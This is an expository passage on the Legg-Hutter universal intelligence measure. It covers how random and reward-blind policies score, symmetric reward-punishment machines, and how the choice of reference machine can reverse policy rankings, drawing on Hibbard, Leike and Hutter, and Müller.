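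The reply also holds for a narrow specialist. If a chess machine keeps pressing left when only pressing right is rewarded, and never adjusts, its low score reflects a real lack of generality. The reply holds too when one agent is at least as good as another on the simple tasks and better on the hard ones, because any positive weights will then rank them correctly. The size of the weights affects the ranking only when each agent does better than the other on some tasks.

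S and D are such a pair. D also solves the simple tasks, but only after one more mistake than S. An agent may well be slower for a reason we would count in its favour, such as considering more possible explanations before settling on one. The learner with a two-cycle memory, for instance, can be slower than the basic learner because it remembers more. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* raises the more general possibility that performance doesn't rise steadily with intelligence at every level of complexity, so a very intelligent being might do worse than less intelligent ones. If that happens on the simplest problems, the weights will magnify its effect on the ranking.

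Legg and Hutter expect a human to find and exploit the structure of extremely simple environments, but say it is hard to know how well a human would do in more complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. They allow that a human's universal intelligence may not be that high compared with some machine learning algorithms. If such an algorithm found the rewarded button a little faster than a person did, that small lead could outweigh the person's advantage in a great many complex environments. If it did, the measure would fail the clear-case test, because most people would still call the person more intelligent.

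## How well do random and reward-blind policies score?

Hardly anyone would rank a machine that acts at random above one that learns. Legg and Hutter expect random action to score lowest, at least among agents that aren't trying to do badly, because it can't exploit even simple regularities. But they admit that some environments give a high reward whatever the agent does. The random agent's score therefore depends on how much weight those environments have.

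### Why the random score isn't fixed

Heaven, which always gives full reward, raises the minimum score, and hell, which never gives any, lowers the maximum, but neither changes how policies rank. A universal prior can put almost all the weight on either one. If heaven gets 98% of the weight, random action scores at least 0.98. If hell gets 98%, random action and AIXI both score at most 0.02. A policy's score can therefore be called low only in comparison with other policies' scores.

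A random policy can score high or low even in environments where actions matter. Suppose an agent has ten buttons. If only one gives a reward, a random policy gets a tenth of the available reward, and if all but one do, it gets nine tenths. The programs for these two environments probably differ in length by only a few bits, and which one is shorter depends on the reference machine.

A tester who only wanted a fixed zero could subtract the random policy's score from every score. Random action would then score 0 on any machine, and the order of the policies wouldn't change. But a policy that always presses left, whatever happens, would still score above zero on a machine that gives more weight to environments where pressing left is rewarded, and below zero on one that does the opposite.

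### Inverting the rewards

Leike and Hutter point out that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high. The lowest-scoring policy, which they call AIXI's twin sister, minimises expected reward and has to predict and plan as well as a maximiser does. Replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns one into the other.

The same replacement gives each environment an inverted version, where the reward is 1 − r wherever the original gives r. Each policy also has a mirror image, which responds to every reward r as the original policy would respond to 1 − r. If a policy has value V in some environment, its mirror image has value 1 − V in the inverted version, because it takes the same actions as the original policy but receives 1 − r in place of each reward r.

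A reward-blind policy is one whose actions don't depend on the rewards it has received, so it is its own mirror image. Random action is an example, and so is always pressing left. If such a policy earns V in an environment, it earns 1 − V in the inverted version, and the average of the two is 1/2. Suppose a prior gives each environment the same weight as its inversion, and all the weights add up to 1. Every reward-blind policy then scores exactly 1/2. Leike and Hutter mention this score only for random action, but the argument covers the others too. (If the weights add up to less than 1, the score is half their total, and it is slightly lower still if some environments can end, since no reward follows in either version.)

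The coin game shows how a policy can score above 1/2. If the coins are fair and value is the average reward per round, guessing at random earns 1/3 in the original game and 2/3 in the inverted one, which rewards wrong guesses. Always guessing 1 earns 1/2 in both. A policy that uses the rewards to identify the game can guess 1 in the original, earning 1/2, and 0 in the inverted game, earning 3/4. It averages 5/8 across the two games, minus a little for the rounds it takes to identify the game.

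This form of inversion doesn't work with Legg and Hutter's original definition, in which an environment's total reward can't exceed 1. If an environment gives a reward of at most 2^−k in cycle k, the inverted environment gives at least 1 − 2^−k, so its total reward is infinite.

### Negative rewards and symmetric machines

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, avoid this problem by allowing negative rewards, or punishments. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and inversion replaces each reward r with −r. They admit only computable environments in which every policy has an expected total reward between −1 and 1. They also require that this total exists, because an environment that alternates between rewards of 1 and −1 has a running total that never converges.

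Their measure also requires a reference machine on which each environment has the same complexity as its inversion. On an ordinary machine, a short routine can flip the signs of any program's rewards, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant. But even a one-bit difference would make one environment's weight twice the other's. Alexander and Hutter show how to remove the difference by modifying any universal prefix machine so that each program begins with an extra bit. If this bit is "positive", the machine runs the rest of the program as before. If it is "negative", the machine also flips the sign of every reward the program reads from the history or outputs. If an environment took 10 bits on the old machine and its inversion took 15, both take 11 on the new one.

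The machine has to detect where the program ends and the history begins, so Alexander and Hutter require an encoding in which no code is the ending of another. An encoding meets this requirement if every code starts with an opening bracket, ends with a closing bracket, and contains no other brackets.

On a symmetric machine, the score of a policy's mirror image is the negative of the policy's own score. This is because the mirror image earns in each environment the negative of what the policy earns in that environment's inversion, and the two environments have equal weights. A reward-blind policy is its own mirror image, so its score equals its own negative and is therefore 0. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* had already given random agents a score of zero by using a first bit that negates rewards.

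Symmetry also removes the advantage of a lucky first action. In the earlier example, a correct press at step k earned 2^−k, and the always-left policy could outscore a learner if *left pays* had more than twice the weight of *right pays*. Now add the inverse of each environment, where the same press loses 2^−k. The always-left policy earns 1 in *left pays* and loses 1 in its inverse, so its total is 0 under any symmetric weighting. The learner presses right first, stays with a button that earns reward, and switches after a loss. After a zero it tries the other button, unless that button has already produced a loss. It earns 1/2 in *left pays* and loses 1/4 in the inverse, and it earns 1 in *right pays* and loses 1/2 in the inverse. Its net gain is 1/4 from the first pair and 1/2 from the second, so it outscores the always-left policy under any symmetric weighting.

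It is harder to accept that Deep Blue scores exactly 0 on a symmetric machine, whatever it does when the environment isn't chess. It scores 0 because it chooses its moves from the position on the board, not from rewards. It gains as much by winning at chess as it loses in the inverted environment, where the same wins earn negative rewards. The agent that predicts rows of zeros and ones also scores 0 if it learns only from observations. These equal scores remove the ranking that Legg found counter-intuitive, but both agents tie with one that acts at random.

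The tie is defensible, because only reward defines an agent's goal in this framework. An agent that plays to win even when winning is punished isn't pursuing the goal it has been given. Alexander and Hutter add that treating positive reward as good is only a convention, and that researchers could just as well have chosen the opposite. But symmetry does more than change labels, because it gives environments that punish winning at chess as much weight as those that reward it. If knowing how to win is a sign of intelligence even in an agent that can't learn from reward, the measure fails the clear-case test here.

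Alexander and Hutter also give an informal argument for opposite scores. They start from a weaker condition, that a policy with a nonzero score shouldn't have the same score as its mirror image. They then consider an agent that tosses a coin at the start and acts either as a policy or as its mirror image throughout. Swapping heads and tails turns this agent into its mirror image but makes no meaningful difference, so by the weaker condition the agent's score must be 0. If that score is the average of the two policies' scores, those scores must be opposite.

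The averaging step needed a proof, because a policy in this framework has no private memory in which to store the result of a coin toss. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves it by constructing a policy that calculates from its past actions how likely it is to be acting as each of the two policies, then chooses its next action with the corresponding probabilities. Its expected reward in every environment is exactly the average of theirs, so its total score is too. The paper also proves that a weak and a strong form of reward-punishment symmetry are equivalent. An agent that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to act as a brilliant maximiser or as its mirror image scores 0, so a score of 0 doesn't imply blindness to reward.

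### What a negative score means

A negative score on a symmetric machine means a policy does worse overall than one that ignores rewards. Alexander and Hutter consider this reasonable for a measure of performance. But they also compare such a policy to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test, which is as hard as getting every question right. Perhaps we should assume the policy wants punishment and call it intelligent. This would fit the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

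Taking the absolute value of the score would give such a policy credit. Random action would then have the lowest possible score, as Legg and Hutter intended, but so would every other reward-blind policy. Alexander and Hutter treat the two versions as equally valid, with the original score measuring performance and the absolute value measuring the ability to push rewards consistently in either direction. The two versions can rank agents differently. A policy that scores −0.1 ranks below one that scores 0.05 in the original version but above it in the absolute version, even if its negative score comes from mistakes rather than from seeking punishment.

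The owner of an agent with a negative score could make it useful by flipping the sign of its rewards, but would first need to know that the score is negative. Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric machine on which no program can determine this for every agent. The machine gives nearly all the weight to one environment and its inversion. The environment gives a reward of 0.01, waits for the agent to submit a computer program, and then takes away 0.51. It runs the program and gives a reward of 1 if the program ever stops, so the total is 0.5 if it stops and −0.5 if it doesn't. In the inversion the first reward is −0.01, so an agent can recognise it and submit nothing. Anyone who could compute the sign of such an agent's score could therefore tell whether its program stops, which no general method can determine. Whether the sign is computable on some other symmetric machine is an open question.

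### Restricting the environments instead

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also want a random agent to score zero, but for a practical reason. If all rewards are positive, even a random agent's total rises as a test goes on, so a higher total may reflect only a longer test. Averaging the reward per step would avoid this, but Legg and Hutter bound the total reward, so every agent's average shrinks towards zero as the test goes on. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore drop the bound, allow rewards between −1 and 1, and use only *balanced* environments, in which a random agent earns zero on average.

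In their example, a robot has three buttons, each under a cell. One cell holds a white ball, one holds a black ball, and one is empty. The reward is 1 for pressing the button under the white ball, −1 for the button under the black ball, and 0 for the button under the empty cell. The environment chooses at random among four arrangements. Two of them have the white ball in the first cell, and none has the black ball there. Always pressing the first button therefore averages 1/2 per step, and always pressing either of the others averages −1/4. Choosing buttons at random averages 0, so the environment is balanced.

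But the policy that earns 1/2 is reward-blind. Balance fixes only the score of a policy that acts uniformly at random, so another reward-blind policy can still gain from an uneven environment. On a symmetric machine, the inverted environment would cancel that gain, whether or not the environments are balanced.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's second condition, *reward sensitivity*, excludes environments in which the agent can lose all influence over its rewards. After any sequence of actions, there must be two ways of continuing, each at most n actions long, that lead to different total rewards. This rules out heaven and hell, which they say are highly probable on many reference machines, as well as environments that later turn into either. The condition still allows environments in which an agent can make an irreversible mistake, as long as its later actions continue to affect its rewards.

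Removing heaven and hell doesn't affect the order, but removing environments with later dead ends can, because agents differ in whether they reach those dead ends. Suppose Legg and Hutter's questioner never ran out of ten-dollar notes. The honest game would be reward-sensitive, but the game with the gun wouldn't be, since nothing a dead player does can affect the reward. A test limited to reward-sensitive environments therefore gives an agent no credit for avoiding a fatal mistake. English draughts fails the condition too, because a player can reach positions in which every move loses. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest repairing such games by scoring a late defeat above an early one, and they present the restriction as a practical measure. (Their full test also adapts to the agent's level.)

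### The order among policies that respond to reward

Fixing the score for random action at zero doesn't guarantee that learners score above zero. In the inverted version of the playground slide, resting gives a small negative reward, climbing gives zero and sliding down gives a large negative reward. Two example agents have already learned what each action leads to. One picks the action with the better immediate reward 95% of the time, and the other picks the action with the better total over the next two rewards 95% of the time.

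| Policy | Slide | Inverted slide | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one reward ahead | 0.08 | −0.32 | −0.24 |
| Uniformly random | 0.225 | −0.225 | 0 |
| Looks two rewards ahead | 0.32 | −0.08 | 0.24 |

The short-sighted agent rests when it should climb and climbs when it should rest, so it does worse than random action on the slide and its inversion combined. If these two environments had enough weight, the agent's total score would be negative. The low score does reflect a failure to plan, but Legg and Hutter intended even short-sighted learners to rank above random action.

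Alexander and Hutter outline a similar symmetry for actions, in which renaming the actions doesn't change an environment's complexity. Under this symmetry, a learner that tries left first scores the same as an otherwise identical one that tries right first. This applies to policies that respond to reward, but we can only use it to compare policies that differ in how they label the actions.

Learner S's speed on easy tasks can still outweigh learner D's mastery of a hard one if we split each weight in that example equally between the task and its inversion. In the inverted button tasks, S again makes two mistakes and D makes three. In the inverted hard task, a learner loses 1/20 for each correct step, and both learners can easily avoid this loss by taking wrong steps. S's lead then doubles, from about 0.003 to about 0.006, because S still does better on the inverted button tasks, while D no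 longer does better on the inverted hard task.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's two conditions don't change the order of S and D either. Removing the environments that always or never give reward doesn't change S's lead. If each step offers two choices and a wrong one gives a reward of −1/20 instead of 0, random action scores zero in the button tasks and the hard task, but every difference between S and D doubles, including D's advantage in the hard task.

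## Can a change of reference machine reverse the ranking?

Learner S's narrow lead over learner D depends on the weights of a few environments, and those weights depend on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter's formula can use any universal prefix machine, and under some of these machines a policy that does nothing scores almost as high as the best policy.

### A machine that favours one environment

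In his 2009 conference paper, Hibbard proves that for any environment μ, there is a reference machine on which a policy's score depends almost entirely on its performance in μ. For any ε > 0, the machine can be chosen so that every policy π scores between V(π, μ)/2 and V(π, μ)/2 + ε.

The construction takes an ordinary universal machine and changes how it reads programs. Suppose ε is 0.01. On the new machine, the one-bit program 1 runs μ. If a program starts with eight zeros, the new machine runs the rest of it as the old machine would. If it starts with one to seven zeros followed by a 1, the new machine runs forever without output. No valid program is the beginning of another, and the new machine can still compute everything the old one could, so it is a universal prefix machine.

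The environment μ now has a complexity of 1 and a weight of 1/2. Every other environment has become eight bits more complex, so its weight is 1/256 of what it was. The old weights summed to at most 1, so all the other environments together now weigh at most 1/256, or about 0.004, and can add no more than that to any score. If two policies' values in μ differ by more than 0.01, the other environments can't affect their order.

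For example, let μ be a chess environment in which Deep Blue nearly always wins. Deep Blue then scores about 0.5, and the agent that predicts only rows of zeros and ones scores close to 0 if it earns nothing at chess. This reference machine gives the order Legg would have expected, since he found the opposite order counter-intuitive. But μ could just as well be an environment that rewards pressing left. The policy that always presses left would then score at least 0.5, which is within 0.004 of the top score.

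AIXI can lose its top position in the same way. In the extended version of his paper, Hibbard describes an environment with a built-in table of everything AIXI might do in its first n steps. The environment gives AIXI no reward in those steps and some other agent full reward. If most of the reward comes early and this environment gets half the weight, the other agent can outscore AIXI. This doesn't contradict AIXI's top score on its own measure, because AIXI still plans with the old machine's weights. Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, concludes that the measure can be unbiased only with some constraint on the choice of machine.

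### Mixing an environment into a prior

Leike and Hutter use a lemma that does the same job for priors. Start with a universal prior whose mixture is ξ, and choose any environment ρ in the class. Multiply all the old weights by q, then add q′ to the weight of ρ, where q is positive and q + q′ is at most 1. Every environment still has a positive weight, and the total is still at most 1, so the result is another universal prior. Its mixture is qξ + q′ρ, and the new score of a policy π is

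q · Υ(π) + q′ · V(π, ρ).

A prior can therefore put 99% of its weight on one environment of our choice and still be universal.

Hibbard's construction produces an actual machine, which answers most of the possible objection that this changes the prior rather than the machine. When the weights depend only on shortest programs, no environment can weigh more than 1/2, since the others need programs too. But the ranking depends only on the proportions between the weights, and adding more zeros in front of the old programs brings μ's share of the total weight as close to 100% as we like.

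*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) reports a general theorem by Wood and colleagues about sequence prediction, where the predictor only watches and doesn't act. Under this theorem, the universal mixtures are exactly the priors that universal machines generate from random bits, so choosing a mixture amounts to choosing a machine.

### A prior under which every policy ties

Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* makes the measure fail the separation test completely. This prior requires the agent to have a finite lifetime, meaning that rewards after some step m don't count.

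Suppose the agent lives for 20 steps and has two buttons. On Leike and Hutter's machine, every program begins with 20 extra bits, one for each step. A 0 leaves the buttons as they are in that step, and a 1 swaps them. The rest is a program for the old machine, which receives the agent's presses after any swaps.

There are 2^20 swap patterns, or about a million, and they all have the same length and so the same weight. Whichever button the agent presses in step 7, half of the weight is on patterns that swap it. The agent can't work out the pattern from experience either, because the bits for the first six steps carry no information about the seventh. In effect, the environment receives random presses whatever the agent does. Every policy, including AIXI, therefore gets the score that random action had on the old machine. (Leike and Hutter count every program for an environment here, not just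 the shortest.)

The result resembles a no-free-lunch theorem, but Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural because it has no program of m bits or fewer. They also point out that the machine has to be chosen to fit the agent's lifetime. The buttons stop swapping after step 20, so if the agent lives longer, its actions can matter again and the theorem no longer applies to that machine.

### A fear that experience never removes

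The *dogmatic prior* doesn't need a finite lifetime. It makes AIXI follow any computable policy π we choose, however poor, unless π's expected future reward becomes extremely low.

Leike and Hutter construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like the universal mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives zero reward from then on. They then mix the two environments into a new mixture,

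ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

With ε = 0.01, ν has a weight of 0.5 and ξ has a weight of 0.005, so an agent that uses ξ′ starts out 100 times as confident in ν as in ξ.

Normally we would expect experience to correct such a bias. But suppose the agent has followed π so far, and let p be the probability that ξ assigns to everything it has observed. Since ν behaves like ξ up to this point, ν also assigns probability p. By Bayes' rule, the updated weight of ν is

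0.5p / (0.5p + 0.005p) = 100/101,

or about 0.990. The p cancels, so the weight of ν is the same after a billion steps as after one. In general it is 1/(1 + ε).

If the agent departs from π now, it expects no reward with probability 100/101 and at most full reward with probability 1/101, so departing is worth at most 1/101 (about 0.0099). Following π is worth the same in ν as in ξ. If that value is above 0.01, following π is the only optimal choice. Suppose π always presses left and AIXI expects this to earn 0.02 of the available reward. AIXI then presses left, even if pressing right would earn the full reward under ξ. It would have to press right to discover that its fear is unfounded, but the fear keeps it from doing so.

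Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's estimate of its own policy's reward still converges to the true value in this situation. But AIXI doesn't learn how much reward other policies would get. In one of their examples, π predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly, so AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half.

AIXI may abandon π if it comes to expect less than ε from it, but a smaller ε delays this. After any history, the expected value of following π is positive, and there are only finitely many histories of up to 90 steps. We can therefore choose an ε below all these values, and AIXI will follow π for 90 steps whatever happens. With the discounting from the lookup-table example, less than 1% of the discount weight remains after that, so AIXI's value is within 0.01 of π's in every environment.

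The construction includes ξ itself in the class of environments. This works for the large class that Leike and Hutter use, but not for Legg and Hutter's original class, which contains only computable environments, because ξ isn't computable. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) avoids this step by pairing each environment with a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π and gives zero reward forever after any departure. It then moves most of the environment's weight to the twin. An agent that follows π never sees evidence that distinguishes the two, so it continues to expect, for the same reason as before, that departing from π would probably end its reward.

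### What this does to the scores

Leike and Hutter draw three conclusions about the Legg-Hutter measure. Υ_ξ is the measure that uses mixture ξ, and AIXI_ξ is the version of AIXI that plans with ξ. In each conclusion, ε can be any positive number, and here it is 0.01.

Corollary 13 fixes the measure and changes AIXI's prior. For every ξ there is a ξ′ such that

Υ_ξ(AIXI_ξ′) < min Υ_ξ + 0.01,

where min Υ_ξ is the lowest possible score. To prove this, Leike and Hutter take a lookup table that copies the reward-minimising policy for long enough to score within 0.005 of the minimum. They then choose a dogmatic prior that makes AIXI imitate the table to within another 0.005.

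This is a problem for AIXI but not really a fault in the measure, since an agent that avoids reward because it expects the alternatives to be worse should rank low. The other two corollaries are a more serious problem for the ranking, because they keep the policy fixed and change the measure.

By Corollary 14, for every AIXI_ξ there is a ξ′ such that

Υ_ξ′(AIXI_ξ) ≤ 0.01 and max Υ_ξ′ ≥ 0.99.

To prove this, suppose AIXI_ξ presses left first, and that 99% of the weight is on an environment that gives zero reward forever if the first action is left and full reward forever otherwise. AIXI_ξ then scores at most 0.01, while a policy that always presses right scores at least 0.99. The proof uses only AIXI_ξ's first action, so it works for any policy that doesn't randomise its first action.

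Corollary 15 promotes any computable policy π. There is a ξ′ such that

Υ_ξ′(π) > max Υ_ξ′ − 0.01.

With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI_ξ′ has the top score on Υ_ξ′ and earns almost exactly what π earns, so π is also near the top. Leike and Hutter point out that π could be the policy of doing nothing. π's score need not be high in absolute terms, but no other policy can beat it by more than 0.01. If the agent has a finite lifetime, a suitable prior makes following π throughout that lifetime the only way to get the top score.

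The environment in the proof of Corollary 14 can also split the scores into two groups. Leike and Hutter give 99.9% of the weight to an environment where one first action leads to full reward forever and the other to none. Every policy that doesn't randomise then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. Policies that randomise fill the gap, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out, because they can toss a coin to choose their first action.

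The new prior ranks every policy that starts with the favoured action above every policy that doesn't, but it keeps the old order within each group. Policies in the same group earn the same reward in the added environment, so the differences between them come only from ξ and are a thousandth of their former size.

### Reversing any pair

A ranking without weights wouldn't depend on the machine. One policy would rank above another if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that no policy outranks another in this way, so such a ranking is impossible. Every policy is therefore *Pareto optimal* (Theorem 18), even one that does nothing. Hutter had earlier proved this only for AIXI, and the result had seemed to show that AIXI was a good policy.

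The proof relies on the environments described earlier, which reproduce a shared history until policies A and B choose different actions, then give full reward forever for B's action and nothing for A's. Leike and Hutter call them "buddy environments" because each one favors one policy over its rivals. B's buddy environment is computable even if B isn't, because its program only needs to contain a finite history and one action.

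Together with the mixing lemma, this gives a stronger result that Leike and Hutter don't state, though it follows from their proofs. For any two policies that choose differently after a shared history, with reward still to come, some prior reverses their order. Suppose A leads B. As more weight moves to B's buddy environment, where B scores higher than A, A's lead from the other environments shrinks in proportion to their remaining weight, so B eventually overtakes A.

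For policies that don't randomise, giving half the weight to B's buddy environment is always enough to put B ahead of A. Suppose A and B act the same for the first ten steps, and each reward counts for 0.95 times as much as the one before. About 60% of the total discount weight then remains when they first act differently. B beats A by 0.6 in its buddy environment. In any other environment, A can beat B by at most 0.6, because they earn the same during the first ten steps, and in an environment like heaven A can't beat B at all. A's lead in the old total is therefore below 0.6. If that lead was 0.3, the new prior halves it to 0.15, while the buddy environment gives B an advantage of 0.3, so B leads by 0.15.

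Hibbard's method turns this prior into a machine with very little change. On the new machine, the program 1 runs B's buddy environment, and a program that starts with 0 runs whatever follows on the old machine, so every old program becomes only one bit longer. If the policies randomise and differ only slightly in how often they make each choice, the buddy environment needs a larger share of the weight, but the argument still works.

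So if every universal machine is acceptable, the ranking fails the convention test for every such pair, including the pair of a learner and a policy that ignores everything it observes.

A change of machine still can't produce every ranking. Suppose four policies all start by pressing left, after which a red or green light may come on. Each policy has a fixed choice of left or right after red and another after green, and the four policies cover all the combinations. After the same light and the same press, they all continue in the same way. Each score is therefore the sum of an amount common to all four, a part that depends on the choice after red, and a part that depends on the choice after green. It follows that the scores of left-left and right-right have the same sum as the scores of left-right and right-left. No machine can therefore rank both left-left and right-right above both of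 the others, although for any two of the four policies, some machine reverses their order.

Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machines, on which random action scores 0, also allow reversals. For example, an environment could give a reward of 0.1 for the first press of either button, then give 0.5 for switching buttons or take away 0.5 for repeating the first press. A learner that repeats what earned a reward and switches after a loss gets 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. In the inverted environment, it first loses 0.1, so it switches and loses another 0.5, for a total of −0.6. If we build Hibbard's machine around this environment and then make it symmetric, the environment and its inversion each have weight 1/4. The learner scores about −0.25 and ranks below random action.

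### Why the invariance theorem doesn't help

These reversals are consistent with the invariance theorem, which limits how much a change of machine can alter any complexity. In prediction, the theorem does limit the effect of the choice of machine. Solomonoff induction predicts by averaging over all programs, weighted by simplicity, and the number of mistakes it makes on a computable sequence of bits is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity. A different machine may allow some extra mistakes, but their number doesn't grow with the length of the sequence.

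A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so it receives the evidence that corrects a bad prior. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if AIXI's prior wrongly predicts that an action will be harmful, AIXI can avoid that action forever and never correct the error. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

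Scores are also unprotected against a change of machine for a simpler reason, unrelated to learning. A constant number of bits in complexity becomes a constant factor in the weights, and scores have too limited a range for that factor to be harmless. Suppose moving from machine U to machine U′ can raise a complexity by at most c bits, the length of an interpreter that lets U′ run U's programs. Every weight, and so every score, then keeps at least a fraction 2^−c of its old size. If c is 10, a policy that scores 0.5 on U is guaranteed a score of only about 0.0005 on U′, which is too low a bound to be of much use.

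Neither Hibbard nor Leike and Hutter give a condition under which the order of two policies survives, but the same bounds provide one. For each environment where A does better than B, multiply A's advantage by the environment's weight, and add up the results. Call the total A's weighted wins, and calculate B's weighted wins in the same way. A ranks higher on U if its weighted wins are larger. In the worst case, the change of machine divides A's weighted wins by 2^c and multiplies B's by 2^c′. The compiler lengths therefore guarantee A's lead only if

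(A's weighted wins) / (B's weighted wins) > 2^(c + c′).

With two 10-bit compilers, A is sure to keep its lead only if its wins are more than 2^20 (about a million) times B's. With two 100-bit compilers, the factor is about 1.6 × 10^60. If B never did better than A in any environment, A would keep its lead on every machine, but B does better in its buddy environment.

If the condition fails, the compiler lengths can't rule out a reversal, but the order may still stay the same. To find out, one would have to look at how the individual weights change.

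In the invented example with six environments, S's weighted wins were 0.00625 + 0.003125 = 0.009375, from the two button tasks, and D's were 0.00625, from the hard task. The ratio is 1.5, which is less than 2^1, so a total change of one bit can reverse the order, as it did in the example.

S's lead is more robust when the hard task takes 20 bits. D's weighted wins are then only 0.4 × 2^−20, so the ratio rises to 24,576, and S stays ahead as long as the compilers' combined length is at most 14 bits. But S ranks higher here because the hard task barely affects the score. Giving simple environments even more of the weight makes some rankings safer against a change of machine, but they may be the rankings we had reason to doubt.

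The same exponential growth appears in recent work on learned predictors. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a predictor trained on sequences from one universal machine and tested on sequences from another. If the two machines' complexities differ by at most c bits, the normalised weights can differ by a factor of up to 4^c, which for 10 bits is again about a million. If the trained predictor falls short of the ideal one by a small amount η in how well it fits the training distribution, the bound on its average extra error after the change of machine includes a term proportional to 4^c · η. This bound holds for sequences of any length, but its constants may be very large. Changing the machine therefore loosens the error guarantee without removing it, whereas it can reverse the ranking of two policies.

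### Constructed machines and ordinary ones

Hibbard, like Leike and Hutter, built each reference machine to produce a particular effect. Leike and Hutter say the machines behind the indifference and dogmatic priors should count as unnatural, and they hope their results will guide the search for a natural one. The theorems prove that machines with these effects exist, but not that two machines chosen for ordinary reasons, such as interpreters for two common programming languages, would put a learner and random action in different orders.

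The effects may be milder on ordinary machines. An environment that punishes every departure from a particular habit needs a program that describes the habit, so it is unlikely to be among the simplest. Another environment punishes the opposite habit. If one program makes an initial right press fatal and another does the same for left, their lengths probably differ by only a few bits, so neither is likely to get the 99% of the weight that the proof of Corollary 14 gives to one of them. Their effects would then largely cancel, and the ranking would depend mostly on other environments.

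This is an expectation about typical machines, and no theorem here supports it. It also applies better to some pairs than to others. Even if ordinary machines agree that a capable learner beats random action, they could still disagree about S and D, because a single bit is enough to reverse their ranking. The theorems don't show how many pairs are that close.

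## Is there a natural reference machine?

Nobody would choose the machines in these proofs for an actual test, so a defender of the measure can accept the theorems and allow only natural machines. This defence needs a rule that excludes contrived machines without relying on how they rank agents. If we called a machine natural because it ranks learners above agents that act at random, the measure would pass the clear-case test on every natural machine only because we had discarded the machines on which it fails.

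### Machines with few states and symbols

Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the reference machine's size. A Turing machine follows a table that gives, for each combination of internal state and tape symbol, the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. With 4 states and 6 symbols, the table has 24 entries, each with 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 possible values. Picking one of the 48^24 possible tables takes about 134 bits. A machine of this size is too small to contain a long list of an agent's likely moves, such as the one in the environment that Hibbard uses against AIXI.

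Limiting the number of states and symbols in a Turing machine's table may not exclude machines that favour a particular environment. An environment that rewards pressing left takes very little to describe, so a machine that gives it a one-bit program may need only a few more table entries than an ordinary machine. A limit low enough to exclude those extra entries would leave only the smallest universal machines, and we have no reason to think that they give sensible weights. Programs have to supply whatever a small table leaves out, so their lengths would depend partly on how awkward the machine is to program. The limit is also specific to Turing machines. The programming language Lisp has no such table, and a limit on some other kind of part would favour different machines.

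Legg and Hutter expect that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly capable agents. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, an agent as powerful as AIXI would score high on any machine if it could first practise on sample environments.

Practice repairs some of the damage. If most of the weight is on an environment that punishes AIXI's usual first action, AIXI would learn to start differently after a few practice environments. But practice doesn't lower the score of a policy that never learns. On a machine with a dogmatic prior for doing nothing, no agent can beat the policy of doing nothing by more than 0.01, however much it practises, because practice doesn't change the weights of the test environments. AIXI and the policy of doing nothing would both score high relative to the maximum there.

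The same paper predicts that the choice of machine will matter for typical learning algorithms, though perhaps not enough to rule out a useful test.

### Machines that emulate each other

Another approach is to average over all universal machines and give the contrived ones very little weight. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller (2010) tried to derive such weights from how easily machines emulate each other.

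Müller's idea is that unnatural machines are hard to emulate in general. His example starts with an ordinary universal machine and a string of a million coin tosses. The ordinary machine almost certainly needs a program of about a million bits to output this string. He then defines a bad machine that outputs the string when its program is 0. If the program starts with 1, the bad machine runs the rest as the ordinary machine would, so it needs only one extra bit to emulate the ordinary machine. But the ordinary machine can't emulate the bad one without a description of the string, which takes about a million bits.

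Müller turns this asymmetry into a random walk. Once a machine has read its first bit, it responds to the rest of its input in a fixed way, and Müller treats that behavior as a new machine. When the bad machine reads a 1, for example, it becomes the ordinary machine. The walk starts at any universal machine and feeds it random bits, avoiding any bit that would produce a non-universal machine. From the bad machine, the walk goes straight to the ordinary one, but it is extremely unlikely to go the other way. Müller hoped that in the long run the walk would spend a fixed share of its time at each machine, wherever it started. He wanted to use these shares, called a stationary distribution, as the weights.

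Unfortunately, he proves that no stationary distribution exists. The proof uses an endless chain of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all 0, it becomes an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it becomes the next machine in the chain. The chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂ and 1/8 at M₃, so the chance of never leaving is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.289.

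A walk that reaches M₁ therefore has at least a 28.9% chance of never coming back. Every universal machine can emulate M₁, so the walk can enter the chain from anywhere, and the long-run share of each machine is zero. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine in it mostly produces a slightly modified copy of itself.

The walk can converge if we restrict it to a smaller set of machines. In Müller's example, every machine resets to one chosen universal machine whenever a particular string of bits appears in its input. If that string is two bits long, the chosen machine gets at least a quarter of the weight. But this brings back the original problem, because someone has to choose the machine and the string.

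Müller gives another proof, which explains why he expects every similar attempt to fail. Suppose we rename the outputs of all the machines in the same way, for instance by swapping 0s and 1s. Any machine that emulated another still does, so the random walk is unchanged. A string and its new name must therefore have the same weight. But different renamings can turn one string into infinitely many others, and infinitely many strings can't share the same positive weight if the total is finite.

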